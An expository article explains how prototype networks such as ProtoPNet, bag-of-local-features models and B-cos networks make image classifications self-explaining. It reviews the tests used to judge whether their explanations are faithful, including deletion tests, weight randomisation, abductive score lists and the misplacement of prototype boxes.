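# Self-explaining image classifiers: prototype networks, bag-of-local-features models, B-cos networks and the tests of their faithfulness

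## What a self-explaining classifier is and how faithfulness is tested

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as species of bird or models of car. The most accurate ones are neural networks, which contain millions of numbers, called weights, that are set by training on labelled examples. Nobody can tell why a network gave a particular answer by reading its weights. A self-explaining classifier is a network whose architecture uses some quantity that a person can inspect directly in calculating the answer, so that this quantity serves as an explanation. The more common alternative is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes for an already trained network.

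Prototype networks explain an answer by comparing the image with examples. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first one, ProtoPNet, which shows a patch of the new photograph next to the training patch it most resembles.

Bag-of-local-features models, or BagNets, score small patches of the image separately. The explanation is a map of those scores, which shows how much each patch contributed to the answer.

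B-cos networks explain an answer by showing the pattern of pixels that contributed to it. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) obtained these pictures by changing the network's basic arithmetic unit.

### From pixels to class scores

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A convolutional network passes this grid through a stack of layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters, often three positions by three, across the grid. At each position, a filter multiplies the numbers under it by its weights and adds up the products. The network then usually applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a simple non-linear function that turns negative results into zero, though it may use another such function. This produces a new grid with one number per filter at each position. Some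 layers also skip positions or merge neighbouring ones, so the grid shrinks while the list of numbers at each position gets longer.

In Chen and colleagues' bird classifier, these layers turn a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid, called the latent grid. Each position holds a feature vector, which is a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. The final stage of the network turns the 49 feature vectors into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

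The receptive field of a feature vector is the set of input pixels that can affect it. After one layer of three-by-three filters, a vector depends on a patch three pixels wide, and after two layers, on a patch five pixels wide. The patch grows faster with each layer once the grid has shrunk. In most deep networks, the receptive field of a vector in the latent grid is much larger than the 32-by-32 square of the photograph that matches its position (224 divided by 7 is 32), and it may cover the entire image. A position in the latent grid is therefore a poor guide to which pixels mattered, and much of the later dispute about prototype networks is about this problem.

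Most of the experiments use three collections of photographs. CUB-200-2011 covers 200 bird species and includes labels for body parts, so prototype networks are usually tested on it. Stanford Cars groups cars by make, model and year. The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes of objects and animals and is the general benchmark for image classification.

### The case for building the explanation in

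*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known argument against explaining black boxes after the fact. Rudin, who also helped design ProtoPNet, argues that a separate explanation must be wrong for some inputs, because one that agreed with the original model everywhere would be equivalent to it and make it unnecessary. Even if the explanation is right 90% of the time, she argues, the user cannot tell which cases are in the other 10%.

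Matching a model's predictions also doesn't make an explanation faithful. Rudin gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Because both inputs correlate with race, a second model could imitate the predictions well with a rule about race, and a defendant would then hear a reason that played no part in the calculation. Rudin's objection to heat maps is that they leave out too much. In one example, the maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" in the same photograph of a dog look essentially the same, which readers can't see when a paper prints only the map for the correct class.

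Rudin rejects the common objection that readable models are less accurate, calling this trade-off a myth. The evidence for her view is fairly good for tables of meaningful measurements. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. The claim was much less secure for images, where Rudin could offer only early prototype networks that came close to the accuracy of the networks from which they derived.

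The logical argument applies to a second model that must imitate the first on every input, but it has less force against an exact account of a single answer. Ordinary ReLU networks already have such an account because, as Böhle and colleagues note, they behave like a linear function for any one image. Each input value is multiplied by a coefficient, and the products add up to the output once the network's constant terms are included. People can make little sense of these coefficients, so the explanation is exact but of little use.

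Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, approached the problem from the readable end. They began with linear regression, where the output is a sum of measured features, each multiplied by a fixed coefficient. Then they replaced the raw features with a small number of learned concepts h₁(x), …, hₖ(x) and let the coefficients vary with the input x:

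f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

The explanation is the list of pairs: how strongly each concept is present, and how much it counts for this input.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola warn that without further constraints on θ in this formula, the model is about as powerful as any deep network and no easier to interpret. For example, suppose the concepts are the raw pixels. For any function f and any non-zero image x, setting θ(x) = f(x)·x/‖x‖² makes the sum exactly f(x). Pixel i then contributes f(x)·xᵢ²/‖x‖², so a map of the contributions shows only which pixels are bright, whatever the network does with them.

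Their remedy is to make the coefficients change slowly from one input to the next. During training they add the penalty ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖, where ∇ₓf is the slope of the output with respect to the input and J holds the slopes of the concepts. When the penalty is small, the model behaves, near each input, like the linear model it displays. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.11% with no penalty to 98.7% with the strongest. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their network reached 78.56%, when good ordinary networks were already well above 90%. The method worked on easy data, but it was unclear whether it would scale to photographs like those in ImageNet.

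### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects the computation that produced the output, whereas plausibility is how convincing people find it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) objected that researchers often conflated the two. Their argument concerned language models but also applies to image classifiers. A program trained to imitate human explanations will sound convincing, but what it writes may have no connection to the classifier's arithmetic. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind if a judge relies on it in sentencing.

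Asking people therefore cannot establish faithfulness, because anyone able to say whether an explanation matches the computation would already understand the computation. Measuring whether users do better work with the explanation doesn't establish it either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heat map marks random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon distrust the punctuation maps and make better decisions, even though the maps reveal nothing about how the classifier works. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out scoring an explanation against human labels of the correct evidence, because a faithful explanation of a classifier's mistake should differ from those labels.

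Jacovi and Goldberg treat inherent interpretability as a claim that must be verified with the same tests that post-hoc methods face, whereas Rudin had written that the explanations of interpretable models "are faithful to what the model actually computes". Jacovi and Goldberg cite the precedent of attention, the weights that many language models use to combine the words of a text. Researchers had treated attention as a built-in explanation until several experiments cast doubt on it.

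The disagreement is about whether the image region shown to the user explains the score. In a prototype network, the similarity scores enter the sum that produces the logit, and no experiment is needed to show this. But the user sees a photograph with a box around, for example, a bird's head, and whether the score depends on the head has to be tested.

Jacovi and Goldberg did not expect any explanation to pass every test, because anything simpler than the full computation loses information. They called instead for grading faithfulness by how far one can trust an explanation, for which models and tasks, and on which inputs.

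### The tests

There is no standard set of tests for faithfulness. In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers on prototype models and related models, and listed non-standardised evaluation as one of the field's open problems. Passing some of the tests in use is much stronger evidence of faithfulness than passing others.

Some properties, called axioms, follow from a method's definition and can be established without data. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) studied attribution maps, which give each input feature, here a pixel, a score for its contribution to the output relative to a baseline such as a black image. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline. Sensitivity means that if the image and the baseline differ in a single feature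 and produce different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score. Dummy means that a feature that never affects the output gets a score of zero.

An explanation based on slope can violate sensitivity. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, but it is flat at x = 2, so an explanation based on the slope there gives x no credit. Completeness alone does not rule out every bad explanation. The bright-pixel map above satisfies it whenever the output for a black image is zero. Only the dummy axiom rules out the map, because the map credits bright pixels even if the network ignores them.

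To compute Shapley values, which come from game theory, researchers switch features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and average each feature's effect on the output. Shapley values satisfy all three axioms, but an image has so many possible orders that researchers can only sample them.

The axioms also don't pick out one correct answer. Suppose the function is the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Shapley values split the credit equally between the two numbers. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, adds up slopes along the straight line from baseline to input and gives all the credit to the first number. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey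 (2026), concludes that every such method rests on assumptions, including one about what it means for a feature to be absent.

A deletion test removes the pixels that an explanation ranks highest and measures how fast the class score falls. An insertion test starts from a blank image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first. A network needs a value for every pixel, so the experimenter has to replace the removed pixels with something, and the score may fall only because the altered image is unlike any the network was trained on.

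Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how serious this is. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant, and a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. The same architecture reached 63.53% when trained from scratch on the damaged photographs. Most of the useful information had therefore survived, and most of the drop in accuracy occurred because the damaged photographs were unlike those the first network was trained on.

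RemOve-And-Retrain retrains the network after each round of deletion. This tests something slightly different, because the retrained network is not the one that was explained and can rely on redundant evidence that the original never used. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns against ranking explanation methods by these scores alone, because the scores depend partly on the structure of the data.

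Deletion rankings also depend on the value used to fill in the removed pixels. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found this when they compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They proved that it happens even for a linear model, where filling with zeros favours methods that multiply the slope by the input, while adding random noise favours the slope alone. None of the existing fill-ins that they tested both removed the information and kept the images natural. Insertion rankings were steadier, but 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the normal range. Both tests also measure only the output, so, as *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out, they place no constraint on the internal computation that produces it.

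Self-explaining classifiers permit a cleaner form of deletion. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola remove a concept by setting its coefficient to zero, without painting over any pixels. However, this checks little beyond the final sum. Testing whether a concept's score depends on the pixels that the user sees beside it still requires changing pixels.

**Randomising the weights.** In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a map depends on the trained network. They replaced the weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Maps of the plain gradient changed, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while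 tracing an output back to the pixels, barely changed when the weights were randomised. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which needs no network or training data. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several rounds of randomisation even though the signs of the values no longer matched, so judging the maps by eye would have been misleading.

Failing this test casts doubt on a method, but passing it is only weak evidence that the method is faithful. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that maps of pure noise score very well, because two samples of noise never resemble each other. They also explained why a faithful map may change only slightly. If the early layers, which have not yet been randomized, do not respond to the grass in a photograph, the grass remains irrelevant whatever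 random layers follow. In their own occlusion test, guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient. The result of the randomization test also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that both methods pass when the experimenter designs a task with controlled distractions.

In an adversarial test, the experimenter searches for a tiny change to the image that alters the explanation but not the classifier's answer. Sarpong and Commey say it is well documented that such attacks can produce arbitrary maps. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure this sensitivity as the largest ratio of change in the explanation to change in the input within a small neighbourhood. In one of their examples, noise that moved the predicted probability by at most 0.0001 visibly altered the post-hoc maps of a handwritten digit.

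Calling such a map unfaithful assumes that a model reaches similar answers on similar inputs by similar reasoning, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg state explicitly. If the network reaches the same answer by different reasoning, a faithful explanation should change too. An attack is more decisive when it alters only the pixels outside a highlighted region. If the score for that region then collapses, the highlight was wrong.

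The simplest localisation test measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out that a map that extends outside the box may be correct, because the leaf under a butterfly, for example, may be real evidence. The grid pointing game avoids the hand-drawn box by tiling images of different classes into one picture and measuring how much of the attribution for a class lands on its own tile. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), a perfect map scores 1.0 and a random one 0.25. A network could still use evidence in a neighbouring tile, so that paper adds a variant, DiFull, which disconnects each class score from all tiles but its own. Any attribution to another tile must then be an error. Gradient-based methods score almost perfectly on DiFull, though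 mainly because the gradient from a disconnected tile is zero by construction.

With computer-generated images, the experimenter knows every part of the scene and can remove one without leaving a painted-over patch. *FunnyBirds* (2023), modelled on CUB-200-2011, provides 50,500 such images of 50 invented species. Every complete bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, so removing one of these never turns it into a valid member of another species. To find out which parts a given network uses, the experimenter still has to remove them and observe the output. The images are also far simpler than photographs, so a network that behaves well on them may not do so on photographs of real birds.

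## How a prototype network turns matches into a decision

A prototype network classifies an image by measuring how close its features are to a set of stored examples. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced a forerunner of ProtoPNet in which each prototype stood for a whole image. An encoder compressed each 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit into 40 numbers, and the network calculated the squared distance from those numbers to each of 15 prototypes. The logit for each digit was a weighted sum of the 15 distances. A large distance from a class's prototype is evidence against that class, so the weights that mattered most were negative. For example, the distance to the prototype that looked like a 0 had a weight of −25.66 in the logit for 0.

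Such a prototype is only a list of 40 numbers, so Li and colleagues also trained a decoder, a network that turns the list back into a picture. They added a term to the training objective that pulled every prototype towards at least one training image. Without it, the decoded pictures no longer looked real. Another term pulled every training image towards at least one prototype, which spread the prototypes out. The prototype network was almost as accurate as an ordinary convolutional network. It scored 99.22% against 99.23% on handwritten digits. At judging the angle of computer-drawn cars, it scored 93.5% against 94.2%, a difference of one image in a test set of 154.

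These images were small and simple. Chen and colleagues report that the decoder fails to produce realistic pictures when trained on natural photographs. The decoder also shows the user a picture that the classifier doesn't use, since the logit depends only on the 40 numbers. ProtoPNet has no decoder. Each of its prototypes is the feature vector of a patch from a training photograph, and the user sees that patch.

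### From photograph to logit

ProtoPNet starts with the convolutional layers of a standard network, called the backbone. Chen and colleagues used backbones from the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet families, all pretrained on ImageNet. After the backbone, they added two layers that recombine the numbers at each position of the grid without mixing positions. The second layer also maps every number into the range from 0 to 1. The output is the latent grid of 7 by 7 feature vectors.

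A prototype p is a vector of the same length as each of these 49. Every class has ten prototypes of its own, which makes 2,000 for the 200 bird species. For each prototype, the network calculates the squared distance d² = ‖z − p‖² to each vector z in the grid. It then turns the distance into a similarity score:

s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The logarithm is natural, and ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. With ε = 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.21, a squared distance of 1 scores 0.69, and very large distances score close to zero. The score rises much more steeply when the match is already close. Halving the squared distance from 0.02 to 0.01 adds 0.68 to the score, while halving it from 2 to 1 adds only 0.29.

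The 49 scores for one prototype make up its similarity map. The network keeps only the highest score, so the logit does not depend on where in the grid the best match lies or on how many other good matches there are. The similarity map also determines the box that a user sees on the photograph, but the box does not affect the logit.

Finally, the network multiplies the 2,000 scores by weights and adds them up, once for each class:

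logitₖ = wₖ₁s₁ + wₖ₂s₂ + … + wₖₘsₘ

Here m is the total number of prototypes, and there is no constant term.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the scores with a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow. Its best match with a prototype of that species' head scores 3.954, and its best match with a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head scores 1.447. If ε is 0.0001, the squared distances are about 0.019 and 0.31. The scores therefore differ less than threefold, although the squared distances differ sixteenfold.

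Suppose, to keep the sum short, that these were the only two species and that each had two prototypes. Let the other clay-coloured sparrow prototype score 2.0 and the other Brewer's sparrow prototype score 1.0. Training starts with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and any other class. The logits are then:

Clay-coloured sparrow: 3.954 + 2.0 − 0.5 × (1.447 + 1.0) = 4.73

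Brewer's sparrow: 1.447 + 1.0 − 0.5 × (3.954 + 2.0) = −0.53

The softmax function turns these logits into a probability of 99.5% for the clay-coloured sparrow. With these starting weights, the negative terms widen the gap between the classes but cannot change which class wins. The logit for class k equals 1.5Sₖ − 0.5T, where Sₖ is the sum of the scores of the class's own prototypes and T is the sum of all scores. Since T is the same for every class, the class with the highest Sₖ always wins.

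### Training in three stages

Training begins with gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce a loss. Chen and colleagues apply it to the convolutional layers and the prototypes together, while holding the final-layer weights at 1 and −0.5. The loss includes the usual penalty for wrong answers and two terms that arrange the feature vectors around the prototypes.

The cluster cost is the smallest squared distance between any of an image's 49 vectors and any prototype of the image's own class, averaged over the training images. Lowering this cost pulls at least one patch of every image towards a prototype of the right class.

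The separation cost is minus the squared distance between an image and the nearest prototype of any other class, again averaged over the training images. Lowering it pushes images away from the prototypes of other classes. A prototype that responds to something common to many species, such as a patch of sky, raises this cost. The fixed weights of −0.5 have a similar effect, because a strong match with another class's prototype lowers the logit of the correct class.

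The cluster cost requires only that one patch lie near one prototype, so it doesn't force the ten prototypes of a class to differ. Elhadri and colleagues list redundancy as a common problem of the early prototype models, which fixed the number of prototypes per class in advance. They attribute the redundancy to parts that distinguish groups of classes rather than a single class.

After gradient descent, a prototype usually does not exactly match the feature vector of any training patch. Projection replaces each prototype with the nearest feature vector from any training image of the same class, so the prototype becomes identical to the vector of a training patch. If the convolutional layers change afterwards, that patch's vector changes too and no longer matches the prototype, so the developer has to repeat the projection.

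The last stage adjusts only the final weights. With the features and prototypes fixed, the problem is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Training minimizes the penalty for wrong answers plus a multiple of the summed absolute values of all weights between a prototype and a class other than its own. The second term pushes those weights from −0.5 to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid arguments by elimination, in which a bird is assigned to one species because it lacks the features of another.

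In the sparrow example, setting the negative weights to zero and leaving the positive ones at 1 gives logits of 5.95 and 2.45. The clay-coloured sparrow still wins, now with a probability of 97.1%, and only its own two prototypes contribute to its logit. A real network comes close to this, but its design doesn't guarantee it. Elhadri and colleagues describe the final weights as constrained to be positive, whereas the original procedure only penalises the weights to other classes. Each bird's logit includes 1,990 terms from other classes' prototypes. If their weights averaged −0.001 and their scores 0.5, they would subtract about 1 from the logit, which is as much as a weak match adds.

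### What the projection theorem guarantees

Projection moves the prototypes, so it can change the network's answers. Chen and colleagues prove a theorem that limits this effect for any image the network classified correctly beforehand. The theorem assumes that:

- each prototype's nearest vector in the image is the same before and after projection;
- every class has the same number of prototypes, m′;
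- the final weights are 1 between a prototype and its own class and 0 otherwise;
- no prototype moves far compared with its distance from the image.

The last assumption depends on a number δ between 0 and 1. A prototype of the correct class may move by at most √(1 + δ) − 1 times its distance from the image's nearest vector, and the square of that distance may not exceed 1 − δ. For a prototype of a wrong class, the limit is its distance from the image's nearest vector multiplied by the smaller of √(1 + δ) − 1 and 1 − 1/√(2 − δ), with √ε then subtracted from the result.

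Under these assumptions, projection lowers the logit of the correct class by at most

Δ = m′ log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

and raises the logit of any wrong class by at most the same amount. If the correct class led by at least 2Δ before projection, it still wins afterwards.

The guarantee covers only very confident predictions. The product (1 + δ)(2 − δ) always lies between 2 and 2.25, so each prototype adds between 0.69 and 0.81 to Δ. With ten prototypes per class, the correct class needs a lead of 2Δ, or at least 13.9, which makes its softmax probability about a million times the runner-up's. The small sparrow example meets the requirement because it has only two prototypes per class. With the negative weights at zero, its lead is 3.51, and the theorem requires at most 3.24.

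The limit on movement is also strict for the closest matches, which matter most. With δ = 0.5, a prototype of the correct class may move by 22% of its distance from the image. For the sparrow's best match, at a distance of 0.14, that is 0.03. A prototype that coincided with one of the image's vectors could not move at all. The final weights to other classes are assumed to be 0. During the first projection they are −0.5, but equal negative weights don't affect which class wins.

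Whether the prototypes move little enough depends on how well training has minimized the cluster cost. Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024), in *This Looks Better than That*, report that projection can lower accuracy early in training and that the effect settles down later. They therefore measure accuracy just before and just after each projection, and stop only after three projections in a row without improvement. Developers can check accuracy after projection directly, and the result is better evidence about a particular network than a theorem whose conditions many images will not meet.

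### Accuracy against the plain backbones

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with its backbone networks alone, without the prototype layer. They trained both on photographs from CUB-200-2011, which they cropped to the bird using the dataset's bounding boxes. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly, averaged over three runs.

| Backbone | Plain network | ProtoPNet | Difference |
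|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6 | 76.1 | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1 | 78.0 | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3 | 79.2 | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5 | 78.0 | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5 | 80.2 | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2 | 80.1 | −2.1 |

The prototype layer raised accuracy for the two weakest backbones and lowered it for the others by up to 3.5 percentage points. On Stanford Cars, accuracy was within 3 points of the plain backbones'.

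Adding the logits of three ProtoPNets with different backbones raised accuracy to 84.8% on the cropped birds and 91.4% on the cars, close to the best specialised models of the time. The combined logit is still a weighted sum of similarity scores, but it draws on 30 prototypes per class, or 6,000 in all for the birds. Accuracy was lower on uncropped bird photographs, where single ProtoPNets with VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161 backbones reached 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7%, and the three together reached 80.8%.

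Later results vary widely. Xu-Darme, Chihani and colleagues (2023) trained ProtoPNet with the original code and default settings and obtained 75.1% accuracy on cropped birds with VGG-19, about three points below the published figure, and 71.4% on Stanford Cars with ResNet-50. The small losses on birds and cars don't carry over to Stanford Dogs, where *Deformable ProtoPNet* (2021) reports that the original ProtoPNet trailed the plain backbones by 3.7 points with VGG-19, 6.8 with DenseNet-161 and 9.0 with ResNet-152.

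Part of the variation comes from settings chosen before training, such as the relative weights of the terms in the training loss. Willard and colleagues found that ProtoPNet is very sensitive to these settings. They searched for good ones automatically and also replaced the distance with cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors. With those two changes, the original design set a record for prototype networks on uncropped CUB-200-2011 photographs. The drop in accuracy from adding a prototype layer thus depends partly on tuning, and the original figures probably overstate it.

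### How many scores fix the decision

Anyone with all 2,000 similarity scores and their weights could recalculate a logit and get exactly the network's result. In practice, a user sees only a few of the best matches, perhaps ten. The scores shown are the ones the network used, but the user can't tell from them whether the other 1,990 changed the answer.

Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) set out to measure this gap in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*. An abductive explanation is a set of facts about an input such that the classifier assigns the same class to every input for which those facts hold. Earlier researchers had looked for such sets among the pixels, which takes a lot of computation and yields lists of pixels that mean little to people. Soria and colleagues used the similarity scores as the facts instead.

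They give an example with two kinds of penguin and five prototypes. A photograph gets scores of 1, 3, 1, 8 and 2. The weights are 10, 10, 7, 0 and 0 for the emperor penguin and 0, 0, 5, 10 and 15 for the royal penguin, so the logits are 47 and 115 and the network classifies the photograph as a royal penguin. A display of only the best match would show the fourth prototype, a royal penguin's beak, with its score of 8. Another photograph could score 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2 and produce the same display, but its logits would be 137 and 115, so the network would classify it as an emperor penguin.

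To find how many scores are enough to determine the prediction, Soria and colleagues list them from the highest down. After adding each one, they work out the worst case for the predicted class. An unlisted prototype can score anything from zero up to the lowest score on the list. For each rival class, they set the scores of unlisted prototypes that favour the rival to this maximum and the scores of those that favour the predicted class to zero. If the predicted class still scores higher than every rival, the list is sufficient and they stop.

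In the sparrow example, the two highest of the four scores are enough to determine the decision. The top score of 3.954 is not enough alone, because both Brewer's sparrow prototypes could also score 3.954, which would give that species the higher total. Once the next score, 2.0, is known, the Brewer's sparrow prototypes can add up to at most 4.0, against 5.954 for the clay-coloured sparrow.

With 200 classes, the list gets much longer. Suppose that the final weights are 1 and 0 and that the scores of the predicted species' listed prototypes add up to 20. A rival species with ten unlisted prototypes could still have a higher total until the lowest score on the list has fallen to 2. By then the list contains every prototype that scores more than 2, whatever its species.

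Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet for each of seven datasets, starting with ten prototypes per class. The table gives the average number of scores needed to guarantee the answer. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and the Oxford datasets contain photos of pets and flowers.

| Dataset | Prototypes at the start | Scores needed, all images | When the answer was right | When it was wrong |
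|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | no errors sampled |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford Pets | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| CUB-200-2011 | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

For the birds, the guarantee requires an average of 239 scores, which is about 12% of the total but far more than anyone would read. On CIFAR-100, it requires about 90% of the scores. Low accuracy does not explain the bird result, because the bird network classified 84% of the test images correctly.

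Soria and colleagues' conclusion that nearly all the original ProtoPNet explanations are misleading is too strong for some of the datasets, because an average above ten doesn't mean that nearly every image needs more than ten scores. For correctly classified cars the average is 12.3, so a display of ten may well be enough for many of them. "Misleading" here also means only that the listed scores leave other answers possible, even though they are correct and contribute to the answer.

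The test is also deliberately pessimistic, because it allows every combination of scores within the limits, even those that no photograph could produce. For instance, one feature vector can't be very close to two prototypes that lie far apart. Soria and colleagues use the triangle inequality to rule out some of these combinations. If a vector lies at distance a from one prototype, and that prototype lies at distance b from another, then the vector's distance from the other prototype is between |a − b| and a + b, so each stated distance limits many others.

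Each fact on this longer kind of list is the distance between one position in the grid and one prototype. A bird photograph has 49 × 2,000 = 98,000 such distances. In a sample of five images per class, the lists for correctly classified birds needed 671 distances on average. The lists for misclassified birds needed all 98,000, so the geometry did not shorten them. A list of 671 distances is no easier to read than one of 217 scores, and Soria and colleagues accept that explanations of this size are arguably not interpretable by people. They regard the size as a finding about prototype networks, not a defect of their method.

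How much this matters depends on the user's question. A user who wants to know why the network preferred a clay-coloured sparrow to a Brewer's sparrow can just compare the ten scores of each species, provided that the weights to other classes are close to zero. Most of the long list serves to rule out the other 198 species. Wrong answers need longer lists, so Soria and colleagues suggest using the length as a sign of uncertainty. The gap between the two highest logits may give much the same warning with less computation.

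The length of the list also depends on the network's design. *Beyond L₂* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to later prototype networks, using newly trained models with accuracies between 81% and 87% on CUB-200-2011. ProtoPNet now needed 314 scores on average. ProtoPool, which shares prototypes among classes, needed 67, and TesNet, which uses cosine similarity, needed 58. PIP-Net, whose final weights are never negative and mostly zero, needed 18.

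Most weights are zero, so few prototypes can affect any one class, and a short list of scores leaves less chance that another class could win. PIP-Net's lists averaged 18 scores, but the standard deviation was 38, so some bird images needed far more. On Oxford Flowers, PIP-Net's shortest lists averaged 103 scores, against 199 for ProtoPNet.

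## How a match is drawn on the image, and whether the drawing is right

The user of a ProtoPNet sees photographs with boxes drawn on them. The calculation of these boxes assumes that a score at one place in the latent grid describes the same place in the photograph. Several groups have tested this assumption since 2021 and found it is often wrong.

### From a 7 by 7 map to a box

Chen and colleagues enlarge a prototype's similarity map from 49 scores to the size of the photograph, 224 by 224 pixels, by interpolating smoothly between the scores. They lay the enlarged map over the photograph in colour to make a heat map. They also draw the smallest rectangle that encloses every pixel whose value in the enlarged map is at or above the 95th percentile. They use the same procedure for the new photograph and for the training photograph that supplied the prototype.

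Some later papers use a lower cut-off. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, use the 90th percentile and attribute it to Chen and colleagues, whose paper gives the 95th. The 95th percentile leaves about 2,500 pixels, enough to fill a square 50 pixels wide, while the 90th leaves enough to fill one 71 pixels wide.

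The cut-off keeps a fixed share of the photograph, so even a prototype that matches nothing well gets a box. The box must also enclose every pixel above the cut-off, so if two opposite corners of the grid have almost equal scores, it can stretch across most of the photograph, even though the logit uses only the higher score. ProtoTree, a prototype network that replaces the weighted sum with a decision tree, avoids this problem by setting all scores except the highest to zero before enlarging the map.

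Chen and colleagues justify the procedure by arguing that the patch corresponding to a prototype should be the one where the prototype's score is highest. This identifies the right position in the latent grid, but not which pixels produced the score there.

### Why the box can be in the wrong place

Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, object that the box is far smaller than the area that can affect the score. They calculated the receptive field of every latent vector and averaged the results over the grid. For most backbones used in prototype networks, the mean receptive field is 100% of the image, so every pixel can affect all 49 vectors. Yet the box suggests that about 5% of the photograph produced the score.

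For VGG-19 the mean is about 70%. A latent vector in this network can depend on a window 268 pixels wide, which is wider than the photograph, so the vector at the centre of the grid can depend on any pixel. For a vector in the corner, much of the window lies outside the photograph, leaving an area of 150 by 150 pixels. Carmichael and colleagues say VGG-19 has the lowest figure of any backbone, but their own results give 52.5% for VGG-16, which Chen and colleagues also used.

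Their other objection is that the classification does not depend on whether a feature stays at the grid position that matches its place in the photograph. Only the highest score counts, so shuffling the 49 vectors would move the boxes but leave every logit unchanged. Convolution tends to preserve an image's layout because each filter covers a small neighbourhood, but it does not guarantee this.

Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023), in *Keep the Faith*, prove that there is no guarantee by constructing a tiny network in which the map is wrong. The input is an image of 3 by 3 pixels. The network has two layers, each with one 3-by-3 filter that has a 1 in its top-left corner and zeros elsewhere. Such a filter copies the value that lies one step up and one step to the left of its centre. A border of zeros around the grid allows the filter to sit on the edge positions. Suppose that the top-left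 pixel is 1 and all the others are 0:

1. The first layer moves one position at a time. When its filter is centred on the middle pixel, it copies the 1 from the top left. The result is a 3 by 3 grid with a 1 in the middle.
2. The second layer moves two positions at a time, so its filter is centred only on the four corners. At the bottom-right corner, it copies the 1 from the middle. The result is a 2 by 2 grid with a 1 at the bottom right.
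3. Enlarging this grid to 3 by 3 gives a map that is brightest at the bottom right.

The map marks the bottom-right pixel, which has no effect on the output whatever its value. Only the top-left pixel matters.

This example violates the dummy axiom. Wolf and colleagues show that the maps also violate completeness, because the values in the enlarged map don't add up to the prototype's distance, which comes from a single latent vector. The cut-off at the 95th percentile violates sensitivity, because pixels below it get no credit even if they affect the score.

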